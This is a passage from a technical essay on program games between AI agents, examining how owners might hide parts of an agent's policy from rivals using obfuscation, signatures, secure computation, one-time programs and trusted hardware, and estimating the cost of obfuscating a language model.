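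Cooperation can return if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose that under partial trust, both sides gain 10 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. Bob now has to keep the cooperation rate from falling below about 88%, because Alice would then switch from full to partial trust, and he would lose more than he gained. At 88%, full trust earns Alice about 5.9, enough to cover the cost of 2. Kovařík and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in which both sides profit, although Bob still occasionally submits a robot that always defects.

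Hiding the random numbers also solves the password problem. If player 2 generates its password at random after player 1 has simulated player 2, player 1 learns only that every password is equally likely, and the joint business can go ahead.

We can infer that an agent that lets a rival run a copy of its program should handle random numbers differently depending on the game. In matching pennies, it should draw them after the rival has committed to its move. In the plain trust game, it should either use a program without random choices or fix the numbers in advance and let the rival run the copy with them, so that one run shows the agent's actual move.

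### Is it worth hiding the algorithm?

Many security experts would advise an owner not to rely on hiding a policy. They follow *Kerckhoffs's principle*, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the keys remain secret.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, disputes this. Poker players hide their cards, but they also hide their character, such as their habits and appetite for risk, which opponents try to work out. In game theory, a game has *imperfect information* if only the cards are hidden, and *incomplete information* if the players' characters are hidden too. Kerckhoffs's principle treats security as a game of imperfect information, where the key is hidden like the cards and the algorithm is known like a player's character. Pavlovic argues that real security is a game of incomplete information, so defenders can improve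 their odds by studying the attacker and concealing their own methods.

The usual reply is that attackers eventually reconstruct the algorithm. Pavlovic's example is the copy protection on DVDs, which depended on hiding a key on every disc. Programmers worked out the system, and its encryption was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key in 18 seconds. He also cites the impossibility proof by Barak and colleagues to support the view that reverse engineering usually succeeds.

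He answers that finding an attack can be hard even when the code is public. He imagines a $1 million bank account protected by a system that nobody could break without also proving that P does not equal NP. That proof carries a $1 million prize, so the thief would leave behind a proof worth at least as much as the stolen money. But this is a thought experiment, and automated search has made attacks easier to find. The program that beat KataGo found KataGo's weakness by training against it.

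The bargaining game supports Pavlovic on one point. Hiding the minimum of 30 is worth 20 units to the agent, and no key can replace that secrecy, because the minimum determines what the agent does. Kerckhoffs's principle is still a good guide to what happens if the secret leaks. An owner's best alternative to a deal is harder to replace than a stolen password. The principle doesn't require publishing a design, so an owner can hide its policy and still write it to limit the damage from exposure.

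### What to publish and what to hide

For each part of a policy, the owner can compare what a rival would do if it knew that part with what it would do if it had to guess. If knowledge makes the rival's best reply better for the owner, that part belongs in the published policy. Otherwise the owner should hide it. Applied to the examples above, this rule, which is an inference from the game theory, gives the following advice:

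| Part of the policy | What a rival does if it knows | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with those who cooperate | Cooperates | Publish |
| Refusing any share below 70 | Offers 70, if it has no better alternative | Publish, if the owner can't back down |
| The real minimum of 30 | Offers 30 | Hide |
| The threat level at which the agent yields | Makes a slightly larger threat | Hide |
| Random numbers in a conflict | Chooses the winning reply | Draw them after the rival commits |
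| Random numbers in a trust game | Trusts the agent if it sees that it will cooperate | Fix and publish them in advance |

Obfuscation won't hide the real minimum or the threat level, so the owner has to leave them out of the runnable copy. For example, the owner can make them private inputs that it supplies only when the game begins. The rival can then test the published rules, but it can't predict any decision that depends on the private inputs.

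## Can the rival be limited to the one run that matters?

Leaving a secret out of the runnable copy protects it, but also stops the rival from checking any decision that depends on the secret. In a one-shot program game, the rival needs to check only one decision, the agent's answer to the program the rival submits. A rival that could get only this answer could still cooperate, but it could not search for weaknesses.

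### Tying a program to one opponent

Suppose Alice and Bob each own an agent. The obvious way for Alice to limit Bob to the one run that matters is to add a check to her program before she obfuscates it. The program then hashes its input and refuses to answer unless the result matches the hash of Bob's file.

This works if Bob finishes his program first and doesn't want the same protection. If both want it, each needs the hash of the other's finished file before finishing their own. They could guess the hash of Alice's finished file, write the guess into Bob's file, write the hash of Bob's file into Alice's, and check whether the guess was right. With 256-bit hashes, each attempt has about a 1/2²⁵⁶ chance of succeeding.

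A digital signature breaks this circle. Alice signs a file with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The following construction is a sketch that combines standard parts, not a published scheme for program games:

1. Each owner creates a pair of keys and writes the public key into its own program. The program answers only if the input comes with a valid signature under that key. The owner then obfuscates the program.
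2. The owners exchange commitments to their finished files, and then the files themselves, so neither can adapt its program to the other's.
3. Alice signs Bob's file and Bob signs Alice's. They exchange the signatures.
4. Bob runs Alice's program on his own file and her signature, and sees what her agent will do. Alice does the same with Bob's program.

Alice's file contains only her public key, which she can create before either program is finished.

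The signature has to fix everything that affects the answer. Suppose Alice's program runs Bob's and takes random numbers from whoever started it. Bob could submit a program that reads its instructions from those numbers, so a single signature would let him test as many strategies as he liked. Alice's program should therefore compute its own random numbers from a hidden key and the signed file.

Programs such as the ε-grounded FairBot are harder to restrict. They need fresh random numbers for each nested run, for example from a counter. Bob's program could then make a different demand at each counter value. If the counter goes up to 200, Bob can test 200 demands, far more than he needs to find a threshold. The restriction therefore suits policies that need few nested runs.

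*Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2024) describes a similar program. It refuses any input without a valid authentication tag and computes its random numbers by hashing the input with the tag. An early version of the paper's definition did not rule out a user finding two valid tags for the same input, which would have produced two different random answers. This error is easy to repeat. Alice avoids it if her random numbers depend on the file but not on the signature.

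Bob still learns how Alice's agent responds to one file of his choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he learns at most one bit from this. If they play again with new files, he can learn another, so finding the threshold would take him ten real games instead of ten private runs. The owner who receives a signature first can also look at the other agent's action and then withhold their own signature. To prevent this, each owner could pay a deposit that they lose if they don't sign.

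### Signatures that exist but nobody can find

If the obfuscator were a perfect black box, the restriction would work, because every input without a valid signature would return a refusal. With indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), this is harder to prove. Ideally, a proof would compare Alice's program with a "stub" that stores her agent's action against Bob's file and refuses everything else. The stub contains nothing else about her policy, so if iO hid the difference between the two programs, the rest of the policy would stay hidden.

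However, the two programs are not equivalent. A signature is a string of bits, so a valid one exists for every possible file, even though nobody can feasibly find it without Alice's key. On those inputs, her program returns an answer and the stub does not, so iO's guarantee does not apply. The stronger differing-inputs obfuscation would be enough, because finding an input on which the programs differ would mean forging a signature.

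A proof under iO therefore requires a scheme whose signatures can be eliminated, much as puncturing removes part of a key. A scheme by Leslie Lamport has this property. For each bit of the input, Alice picks two random 128-bit strings, one for 0 and one for 1. Her program stores the 256-bit output of the earlier generator *G* for each string. To sign a file, she releases the string that matches each of its bits. The program checks the signature by applying *G* to these strings and comparing the results with the stored values.

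In the proof, one replaces the stored values for the strings that Alice never released with truly random 256-bit strings. Nobody can notice the change, because outputs of *G* look random. But it is now almost certain that no valid signature exists for any other file. For a file of a million bits, the chance of an exception is at most

10⁶ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³³.

Alice's program and the stub now compute the same function, so iO hides which one Bob has.

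The argument requires Bob to choose his file before he sees Alice's, so a complete proof would also have to cover the commitments. It protects only one side, because Alice's program stores two 256-bit values for every bit of Bob's file. Her file is therefore longer than his, and protecting Bob the same way would require his to be longer than hers. If both want protection, they have to sign short hashes of the files. Other files with the same hash then exist, even if nobody can find them, so the two programs again differ on some inputs. A proof for this case would need a hash function designed to work with iO.

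Alice could also avoid iO by using "token-based obfuscation", where the user needs a token from the owner for each input. *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2012) proposed this method, whose security rests on a well-studied problem, learning with errors. Like a signature, a token requires the owner to take part once more after handing over the program.

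### Running both programs together

If both owners are available, they can use *secure two-party computation*, which lets two parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs without showing each other those inputs. Here the inputs are the two policies, and the function runs them against each other and outputs the two actions.

Andrew Yao's method of *garbled circuits* works as follows:

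1. Alice writes the agreed computation as a circuit. For every wire she picks two random keys, one standing for 0 and one for 1.
2. For each gate, she makes a table with four rows, one for each combination of input bits. Each row contains the key for the correct output bit, encrypted with the two input keys. For an AND gate, three rows contain the key for 0 and one contains the key for 1. She then shuffles the rows.
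3. She sends Bob the tables and the keys for the bits of her own policy. The keys look random, so he can't tell which bits they stand for.
4. Bob gets the keys for the bits of his policy by *oblivious transfer*, a protocol in which he receives one key of each pair and Alice does not learn which.
5. At each gate, Bob's two keys open exactly one row and give him the key for the next wire. At the end, a list from Alice turns the final keys into actions.

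In this basic version, Bob has to trust Alice to garble the computation they agreed on, since she could instead garble one that outputs his code. Stronger protocols let him check that she garbled the right one. He also sees the result first and could leave without sharing it, so these owners need deposits too.

With 128-bit keys, each table takes 64 bytes, so a policy with a million gates takes 64 megabytes. A language model with 7 billion parameters would take about 29 terabytes per token, because it uses each parameter at least once per token and multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the usual method takes at least 64 AND gates. Newer techniques reduce this considerably, but secure computation is still far more practical for a short negotiating program than for a large neural network.

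Secure computation hides Alice's code from Bob, but not necessarily from Bob's program. If the agreed function gives each program the other's full code, CliqueBot and the proof-based DUPOC work again, because the code inside the computation isn't obfuscated. But Bob could submit a program that reads Alice's concession threshold and makes a threat just above it. Although Bob would see only the resulting actions, Alice would lose as much as if she had published her code. We can infer that the owners should agree on a function that shows Bob's program only how Alice's program responds to it, unless the game leaves little room for exploitation.

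With real cryptography, honest play is not strictly a Nash equilibrium, because Bob could try to guess Alice's keys. His chance of success is negligible but not zero, so he expects slightly more from guessing than from playing honestly. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) defines a *pseudo-Nash equilibrium*, which ignores such gains. In this equilibrium, a player that compared its average payoffs over a polynomial number of games would not notice an advantage from deviating. The paper proves that a Nash equilibrium under perfect cryptography becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real cryptography replaces the perfect version.

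Their result covers cryptography that relies on facts about the world, such as the hardness of a problem or the security of a chip. It doesn't cover assumptions about behaviour, such as "most participants are honest". This limit matters if owners hand the computation to a committee whose members each hold a share of the secrets. Suegami and Bottazzi report that confidential smart contracts built from today's cryptography depend on such committees. The committee's work grows with demand, which leaves fewer parties able to take part and makes collusion more likely.

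### Programs that run only once

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) proposed programs that the recipient can run offline on one input of its choice, after which they stop working. Software alone cannot enforce this limit, because the recipient can save a copy before the first run, and the copy has no record of that run.

Their solution adds a very simple device called a *one-time memory*. It holds two keys, releases whichever one the user asks for, and never gives out the other. Alice garbles her program and puts the two keys for each input wire into a separate one-time memory. Bob can get only one key per wire, so he can evaluate the circuit on only one input. The memories replace the oblivious transfer, so Alice doesn't need to be online. To give Bob five runs, she sends five such programs.

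Goldwasser and colleagues preferred one-time memories to a protected processor that runs the whole program. Such a processor uses its secret key at every step, so an attacker who measures its power use or timing may recover the key and then the program. A one-time memory never accesses the key that the user didn't choose. It only needs to keep the memory it hasn't accessed secret and prevent anyone from resetting the single bit that records its use.

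In a blog post also called *One-Time Programs*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2022) wrote that he knew of nobody who had built these devices. He and his colleagues looked for a substitute in the "counter lockboxes" of phones and cloud services, which store a key behind a password and erase it after too many wrong guesses. Suppose Alice puts one key in a lockbox with the password "0" and the other in a lockbox with the password "1", allows one attempt at each, and shuffles the boxes. An honest Bob who wants the first key tries "0" on both boxes. A dishonest Bob tries "0" on one box and, if it opens, "1" on the other. This gets him both keys half the time, so Alice needs more boxes for each bit.

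One-time programs do not fit program games very well. Each input bit needs its own memory, so if Bob's program is a one-megabyte file, Alice has to supply eight million memories. Bob can also use his run on a test program instead of the one he will submit. If both agents are one-time programs, neither can take the other as input, because part of each is a physical device.

For some policies, even one run reveals too much. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, call a function *unlockable* if the answer to one particular input reveals all its other answers. Their example is *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b*, where *a* is secret and the user chooses *b*. Choosing *b* = 0 reveals *a*. An agent has the same weakness if, when it refuses an offer, it names the smallest offer it would have accepted.

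### Can quantum states replace the hardware?

Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one can destroy it, so quantum states might seem to allow one-time programs without special devices. But Broadbent and colleagues proved that this is impossible for every function that isn't unlockable. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*, describe the attack for programs without random choices:

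1. The rival runs the program on an input *x* without measuring anything along the way.
2. It measures only the output *f*(*x*). Since only one result was possible, the measurement does not disturb the state.
3. It runs the computation backwards, which restores the original program, and starts again with a different input.

If the program's output is random, measuring it picks one of many possible results, and the rival may be unable to undo the measurement. Gunn and Movassagh use this effect in a scheme that gives the user an obfuscated program and a small quantum token that can authenticate one input of the user's choice. The token's size doesn't depend on the program's, so a small quantum device might protect a large model. Their proof treats the obfuscator as a perfect black box. It also requires that no single answer to any input be likely, which rules out an agent that only outputs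 "cooperate" or "defect".

Even when a program's answers are long and varied, a rival can learn any part that is predictable from the input. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, describe a program whose possible answers to any one input all have the same parity. A rival can extract the parity for one input, restore the program and repeat this with the next input. We can infer that a negotiating agent that words its replies randomly but always refuses a given offer would leak its decisions in the same way. The paper also shows that for programs without random choices, the best possible one-time program protects no better than the best possible obfuscated one, which the rival can run without limit.

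According to *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025), quantum states can still help make one-time memories when combined with simpler hardware, namely trusted chips that keep no record of earlier uses. The user must be unable to send the chip a superposition of several queries.

### Inspecting encrypted code

In the encrypted inspection protocol described earlier, Alice encrypts her agent's code and Bob runs a checking program on it without decrypting it. The result is an encrypted 0 or 1 with Bob's signature. Alice decrypts this result and returns it to Bob. She can confirm that the answer is a single bit, but she can't tell what the program checked, so Bob can extract any one bit he likes.

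That bit can help the rival a lot. In the earlier bargaining game over 100 units, the rival knows only that the agent's minimum lies between 0 and 60. It offers 50 and keeps about 41.7 on average. If it can first ask whether the minimum is above 30, it offers 30 after a "no" and 60 after a "yes". The agent always accepts, and the rival keeps 70 or 40, an average of 55.

Alice also has to use an encryption scheme that encrypts the same digit differently each time. Otherwise Bob would learn from one exchange what an encrypted 1 looks like. He could then run other checks on the encrypted code and recognise the answers without asking her to decrypt them.

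Alice and Bob could repair the protocol by agreeing on the checking program in advance. Bob would attach a zero-knowledge proof that he ran it, and Alice would decrypt only if the proof was valid. This would remove the main flaw, but the proof would add work to computation on encrypted data, which is already far slower than ordinary computation. The protocol also checks only Alice's code, so they have to repeat it with their roles reversed.

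### Trusting a chip

Alice and Bob could instead load both programs into the protected area of a processor, which runs them and outputs only the actions. Hardware attestation lets each of them check that the chip has loaded the agreed software. The programs run at close to normal speed, so of the cryptographic and hardware methods here, only this one could plausibly handle a large neural network today.

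The security of these chips is questionable. Green said in 2022 that researchers kept breaking SGX, Intel's version of this technology. In October 2025, university researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including keys that sign attestations.

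The attack requires physical access to the machine. If the computation runs on Alice's server, she has that access and a motive to use it. She could read Bob's policy, or use a stolen attestation key to convince him that her server runs software that it doesn't. The machine should therefore be in a data centre that neither of them controls, but both would then have to trust its operator.

### Limits on hosted access

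Hosted access needs no special hardware or obfuscation. Alice keeps her agent on her own server, asks Bob for the hash of the program he will submit, and answers one query about the file that matches it. The usual drawbacks, as Gunn and Movassagh point out, are that the user has to contact the owner for every run and the owner needs a reliable server.

If Alice allows more than one query, a limit slows Bob down but may not stop him. Five yes-or-no answers reduce 1,024 possible thresholds to 32. If Bob can register under ten names and ask one question under each, he can find the exact threshold. Logs help Alice detect him, since demands of 512, 256 and 128 in a row are clearly a binary search, but he could spread them among ordinary offers.

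Bob gives up information too, because he has to send Alice his programs to test them against her agent, and she can study his strategy before the game. She also knows which queries are tests and could give misleading answers, so Bob needs her to commit to a program in advance and prove that each answer came from it. He can protect his code by sending an obfuscated file, but Alice then has a copy of his agent that she can run, while he has only one answer from hers.

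### Disclosing secrets only to those who disclose

The methods so far limit what the rival learns, but sometimes both sides would gain from sharing a secret, as in the border dispute described earlier.

Game theorists often expect players to reveal private facts voluntarily. If players can prove how strong they are, the strongest will do so. Silence then suggests weakness, so the next strongest also have reason to disclose, and so on. This fails in the border dispute because country 2 can't prove its strength without also exposing its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore make disclosure by each player's commitment device depend on the other players' devices. If all the devices match, they disclose their players' private facts and carry out an agreed plan, which can include not exploiting the weak point. If one player submits a different device, the others withhold their players' private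 facts and punish that player.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting. A set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. It must be feasible, and each player, given its own private facts, must expect at least what it could get if the others punished it without revealing their private facts. The theorem covers every efficient outcome, including a division of the territory without war.

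Matching devices are as brittle as CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend the ε-grounded FairBot. Their program simulates the other programs to see whether they disclose and whether they cooperate, and normally does both only if they do. Shared random numbers ensure that the simulations end without telling a program whether it is in one. The equilibrium is approximate. A player can gain at most

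*u*[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1]

by submitting a different program, where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. With *u* = 4 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.08.

The theorem doesn't cover how to keep the secrets in the meantime. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a counterpart may be able to read an agent's private information from its source code. They suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box. The copies report only the chosen actions and the facts the devices agreed to disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send anything else. Secure computation could provide such a box, as could a trusted chip if the owners are willing to rely on it.

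The table compares all these methods. "Online" means that the owners have to exchange messages after handing over their programs or devices.

| Method | What leaks | Whom or what the owners must trust | Must both be online? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-restricted program | The action against the submitted program, and the program's size | The obfuscator, and a construction without a complete proof | Yes, to exchange signatures | That of iO |
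| Secure two-party computation | The actions, and any secret that the agreed function lets a program exploit | The cryptography | Yes, throughout | 64 MB per million gates in the basic version |
| One-time program with hardware | One answer, on any input the rival chooses | The maker of the memories | No | One memory per input bit, and no known supplier |
| Quantum one-time program | One varied answer, but any predictable decision on many inputs | The obfuscator and the quantum token | No | That of obfuscation, plus quantum equipment |
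| Encrypted inspection | Any one bit of the code per exchange | The cryptography, and the inspector's choice of question | Yes | Very slow computation |
| Trusted hardware | The actions, or all the code if someone breaks the chip | The chip's maker and whoever has physical access | Only to load and check the programs | Close to that of an ordinary run |
| Hosted access | Every answer the owner allows, and the rival's queries | The host, unless it proves its answers | Yes | Low without proofs |
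| Conditional disclosure | Private facts, to those whose programs disclose and cooperate | The box in which the programs meet | Depends on the box | Repeated simulations, plus the cost of the box |

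## Could an AI agent be obfuscated with the methods of 2026?

The input-restricted programs in the previous section are useful only if someone can obfuscate an agent. That requires indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to exist, its underlying assumptions to be safe, and the amount of computation to be practical. Cryptographers now have good reason to think that iO exists, but they have not settled which version would survive a quantum computer. iO also takes too much computation to use on anything as large as a neural network.

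### From a broken candidate to a theorem

Sanjam Garg and five colleagues proposed the first general obfuscator in 2013, twelve years after Barak and colleagues defined the goal. It relies on a *multilinear map*, which encodes numbers so that anyone can add and multiply them without knowing what they are. A public test then shows whether the result is zero, which gives the program's output.

The zero test was a weak point. When the result is zero, the test leaves a small number that depends on the secrets behind the encodings, and attackers learned to recover those secrets by combining many of these numbers. Jain, Lin and Sahai describe how cryptographers repeatedly repaired constructions and others broke the repairs. Most of these constructions had no security proof from a simple assumption, and others relied on assumptions their inventors made up for the purpose.

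Researchers then looked for obfuscators that multiply hidden numbers fewer times. They got down to products of three numbers, but the only known maps for three had the same flaws as those for many. Products of two were more promising, because cryptographers had long used elliptic curves to build *bilinear maps*, which allow exactly one multiplication. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, reached this point with a proof from four well-studied assumptions, and they later removed one of the four. Their theorem now states that iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if the following problems are hard:

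- *Learning parity with noise.* Someone picks *k* secret numbers and publishes many random linear equations about them, but adds a random error to a small share of the equations. Nobody should be able to tell the published results from random numbers.
- *Inverting a local generator.* A generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, such as five. With a stretch of *n*^1.1, a seed of one million bits becomes about four million.
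- *The decision linear problem.* On a suitable elliptic curve, one can publish *g*ˣ without revealing *x*. Given *g*, *g*ˣ, *g*ʸ, *g*^(*xr*) and *g*^(*ys*), nobody should be able to tell *g*^(*r*+*s*) from a random element.

A little arithmetic shows why errors make the equations hard to solve. Suppose there are 10,000 secret numbers and 1% of the equations contain an error. An attacker who picks 10,000 equations can solve them with school algebra, but only if none of them has an error. The chance of that is

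0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

All three problems are older than the 2013 obfuscator, and cryptographers have used them for purposes other than obfuscation. The theorem requires them to be so hard that an attacker's advantage shrinks almost exponentially as the security parameter grows, a stricter condition than negligible advantage.

Practical obfuscation tools have no comparable support. Jain, Lin and Sahai report that a 2021 contest for such tools received 97 obfuscated programs, and that attackers broke all of them before it ended.

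### Protection against quantum computers

A large quantum computer would break this construction, because it could recover *x* from *g*ˣ. The owner can't take back an obfuscated file once it is shared, so a rival could keep it until such a machine exists. That hardly matters if the file hides the reasoning behind a land purchase next week, but it matters more if the file contains a key that the owner will still be using years later.

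Cryptographers would therefore like to build iO from *learning with errors* (LWE), a problem that appears to resist quantum computers. It also concerns noisy linear equations, but in LWE every equation has a small error. In most attempts, the owner encrypts the program, and the user runs it in encrypted form and gets encrypted outputs. The owner also supplies a hint that should decrypt the outputs and nothing else. Showing that the hint doesn't reveal too much is difficult, and each proposal has needed a new assumption that it doesn't.

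Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, reviewed how these assumptions had fared:

| Assumption | What cryptographers found | Source of the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness | A counterexample | The hint |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | A counterexample | Noise that the hint reveals |
| Subspace flooding | An attack | The hint |
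| Private-coin evasive LWE | A counterexample, by Hsieh and colleagues themselves | Noise that the hint reveals |

A counterexample here is a specific choice of details for which the assumption fails. It shows that the general statement is false, but it does not necessarily break every scheme that relies on the assumption.

Evasive LWE matters most for the implementations below. Roughly, it concerns two sets of noisy equations with the same secret, and a hint that converts the first set into the second. The assumption is that if both sets together look random, the first set still looks random to someone who has the hint, since the hint seems to provide only the second set. But the converted equations contain noise left over from the conversion, which can have a pattern. In "private-coin" versions, some of the random choices behind the equations stay secret.

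*Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* (Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, December 2025) presents further attacks on this family. Two target assumptions behind obfuscators for pseudorandom functions. Others target "public-coin" versions, in which no random choices are secret and which many cryptographers had considered safe. One of the public-coin attacks works only for unnatural parameters.

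Two new assumptions from 2025 are meant to avoid these weaknesses. Hsieh and colleagues use hints that look random on their own. Each hint satisfies an equation exactly, so it leaves no obvious leftover noise for an attacker to study. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) also makes the hints as random as correct decryption allows. Both papers explain why known attacks don't apply directly, but neither assumption has been studied for decades, as learning parity with noise has.

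Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) wrote in December that every current lattice-based candidate rests on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which cryptographers have broken. Their method would let cryptographers concentrate on the narrower task of obfuscating pseudorandom functions securely. If that can be done, and if learning with errors (LWE) is hard enough, the method extends the obfuscation to all circuits.

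As of 2026, iO therefore has a solid theoretical basis against ordinary computers, but its security against quantum computers is still a conjecture with a poor record.

### Programs that people have obfuscated

Jain, Lin and Sahai did not provide a usable program with their theorem. Their method first builds functional encryption, in which a special key reveals one function of some encrypted data, and then turns it into iO through a complex transformation. They list practical efficiency as an open problem, and the measured figures come from other constructions.

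Apon, Huang and colleagues, in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, built the first working obfuscator in 2014, using multilinear maps. They obfuscated password checks on a machine with one terabyte of memory, using up to 32 processor cores:

| Password length | Time to obfuscate | Size of the result | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 17 minutes | 1.75 GB | 58 seconds |
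| 12 bits | 81 minutes | 9.07 GB | 3.6 minutes |
| 16 bits | 6.5 hours | 31.13 GB | 11 minutes |

The largest of these programs has only 15 AND gates. (Elsewhere the paper gives slower times for it, about 9 hours to obfuscate and 3.3 hours to run, perhaps measured before the code was corrected.) Apon and colleagues chose the lowest security level they considered reasonable. They also pointed out that for a password check, publishing a hash of the password is far more efficient.

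They also published an obfuscated 14-bit password check as a challenge. No obfuscator can prevent someone from trying every password, and four other researchers sped up the evaluation and tried all 16,384 in about 17.5 minutes on 22 machines.

The most active recent effort is Machina iO, a team funded by the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. Its construction, Diamond iO, replaces the computationally intensive transformation from functional encryption to iO, which requires running an encryption algorithm inside a decryption for every input bit when the program is evaluated. In Diamond iO, the owner publishes two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and the user multiplies the ones that match the input. With 64 input bits, 128 matrices cover all 2⁶⁴ inputs.

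The team announced its first experiments in May 2025 in *Hello, World*, from PSE, the foundation's research group. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter that interviewed the team, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file. If 4 bits is the length of the input, the function has only 16 possible inputs, so anyone could list every input and its output by hand.

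Even this was only part of an obfuscator, as *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025) explains. The software hid a key built into the program rather than the whole circuit, and it could perform only linear operations on the encrypted data. It left out the hashing step that would turn the method into full iO. The team could not prove its pseudorandom function secure, and the chosen parameters might be too optimistic. However, the matrix technique worked as the theory describes.

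In their estimates for the complete scheme, in the June 2026 revision of the Diamond iO paper, Suegami and colleagues put the new transformation at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster than the old one. Decryption in the functional encryption scheme now takes nearly all of the estimated running time, and the transformation takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent.

These ratios sound impressive, but they also imply an enormous total. Multiplying the matrices must take longer than a nanosecond, in which a processor completes only a few steps. Since 10⁻³¹ percent is a fraction of 10⁻³³, one evaluation would take more than

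10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³³ = 10²⁴ seconds,

or about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. This calculation is an inference from the published ratio, and it applies to the pseudorandom functions that the estimate covers. Suegami and colleagues themselves say that iO "remains far from practical". The 2025 experiment finished in hours presumably because it left out most of the expensive work.

The new scheme also depends on private-coin evasive LWE and on a further assumption, "all-product LWE". Suegami replied that rounding certain values, or using an honestly designed pseudorandom function, can block the attacks of 2025. The 2026 revision also explains why an older attack does not break all-product LWE. These answers address the attacks known so far, as the repairs to multilinear maps addressed those known at the time.

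### Did the team reach 64 bits?

PSE's team planned to obfuscate and run a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. *Machina iO*, the team's roadmap, called this the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". At a billion inputs per second, a rival would need almost 600 years to tabulate a function with 64 input bits.

In May 2026 the roadmap was 10% complete. By August, PSE's list of posts on obfuscation included a new series about decryption keys for encrypted computation, but no 64-bit result. The quarter ended on 30 September, and it is unconfirmed whether the team met its goal.

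In *MachinaIO*, the team's project proposal, Sora and Enrico planned to have a method for "noise refreshing" by a conference in November 2025, but the 2026 roadmap still lists it as a task for the second quarter. The method is supposed to remove the small errors that build up as the user inserts more input bits, so that the parameters no longer grow with the length of the input.

### A shortcut through hardware

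*HardCODE* (Saha, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) claims the first practical demonstration of iO, with very small overheads. The method needs a tamper-proof device that stores a secret key. It also assumes that one-way functions exist and that a kind of scrambling network used in many ciphers is secure, which cryptographers have studied widely but not proved.

The demonstration circuit, C-17, is a standard test case for chip designers. It has six gates and five inputs, so its truth table has only 32 rows. The result may still be useful, since the method is meant to work for circuits of any polynomial size and ordinary hardware security modules can hold the key. But the rival would need the device for every run, so the result doesn't show that an owner can hand over a file that is secure by itself. The owner would also have to trust the device to keep its key secret while the rival has it. The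 attacks on Intel and AMD processors in the previous section show how difficult that can be.

### How much growth is unavoidable?

An obfuscated program has to be larger than the original, but perhaps not by much. In *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2026), Lu, Mazor and colleagues proved that an efficient obfuscator for general circuits with several output bits must add on the order of *s*/log *s* gates to a circuit with *s* gates. This holds unless all problems in NP have fast randomised algorithms, which hardly anyone believes.

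For a circuit with one million gates, log₂ *s* is about 20, so the minimum is about 50,000 extra gates times an unspecified constant. An existing construction produces programs about twice as long as the original, plus an amount that depends on the input length and not on the program's size. In theory, obfuscating a huge program need not make it much more than twice as large, but with all known methods the additional amount is far too large to be practical.

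Lu and colleagues also study small programs that look things up in a large external database. They prove that, again unless NP is easy, no general method can obfuscate such a program with a reasonable increase in its size while leaving the database as it is. For an AI agent, the database could be the file of network weights. An owner therefore cannot count on a general method to hide how a small program uses a large public weight file, unless the method also obfuscates the weights.

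### Fifteen gates and a language model

The 16-bit password check gives a rough idea of what it would take to obfuscate a language model directly. By the estimate in the previous section, a model with 7 billion parameters needs at least 64 AND gates per parameter for each token. One forward pass, the computation that produces one token, therefore needs at least

7 × 10⁹ × 64 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹¹ AND gates.

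That is about 30 billion times as many as the password check has. If each gate cost as much as it did in 2014, the figures would be:

| | Password check, measured | One forward pass, at the same cost per gate |
|---|---|---|
| AND gates | 15 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Time to obfuscate | 6.5 hours | 22 million years |
| Size | 31 GB | 930 billion GB |
| Time for one run | 11 minutes | 620,000 years |

The calculation understates the difficulty of obfuscating an agent, because each gate takes more resources as the program grows. Between the 8-bit and the 16-bit password check, the number of gates roughly doubled, but the file became 18 times as large. The comparison also uses a small model and a single token, while an agent may produce thousands of tokens before it acts. Hardware and methods have improved since 2014, but the time for one run would have to halve about 44 times to reach one second. Even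 if somebody obfuscated a program a thousand times larger than the password check, the model would still be 30 million times larger than that program.

The length of the input is another obstacle. Identifying one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits, so the 64-bit input that Machina iO is aiming for would hold three tokens. In a program game, the input is the rival's whole program, which would be eight million bits for a one-megabyte file.

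### Obfuscating only the last step

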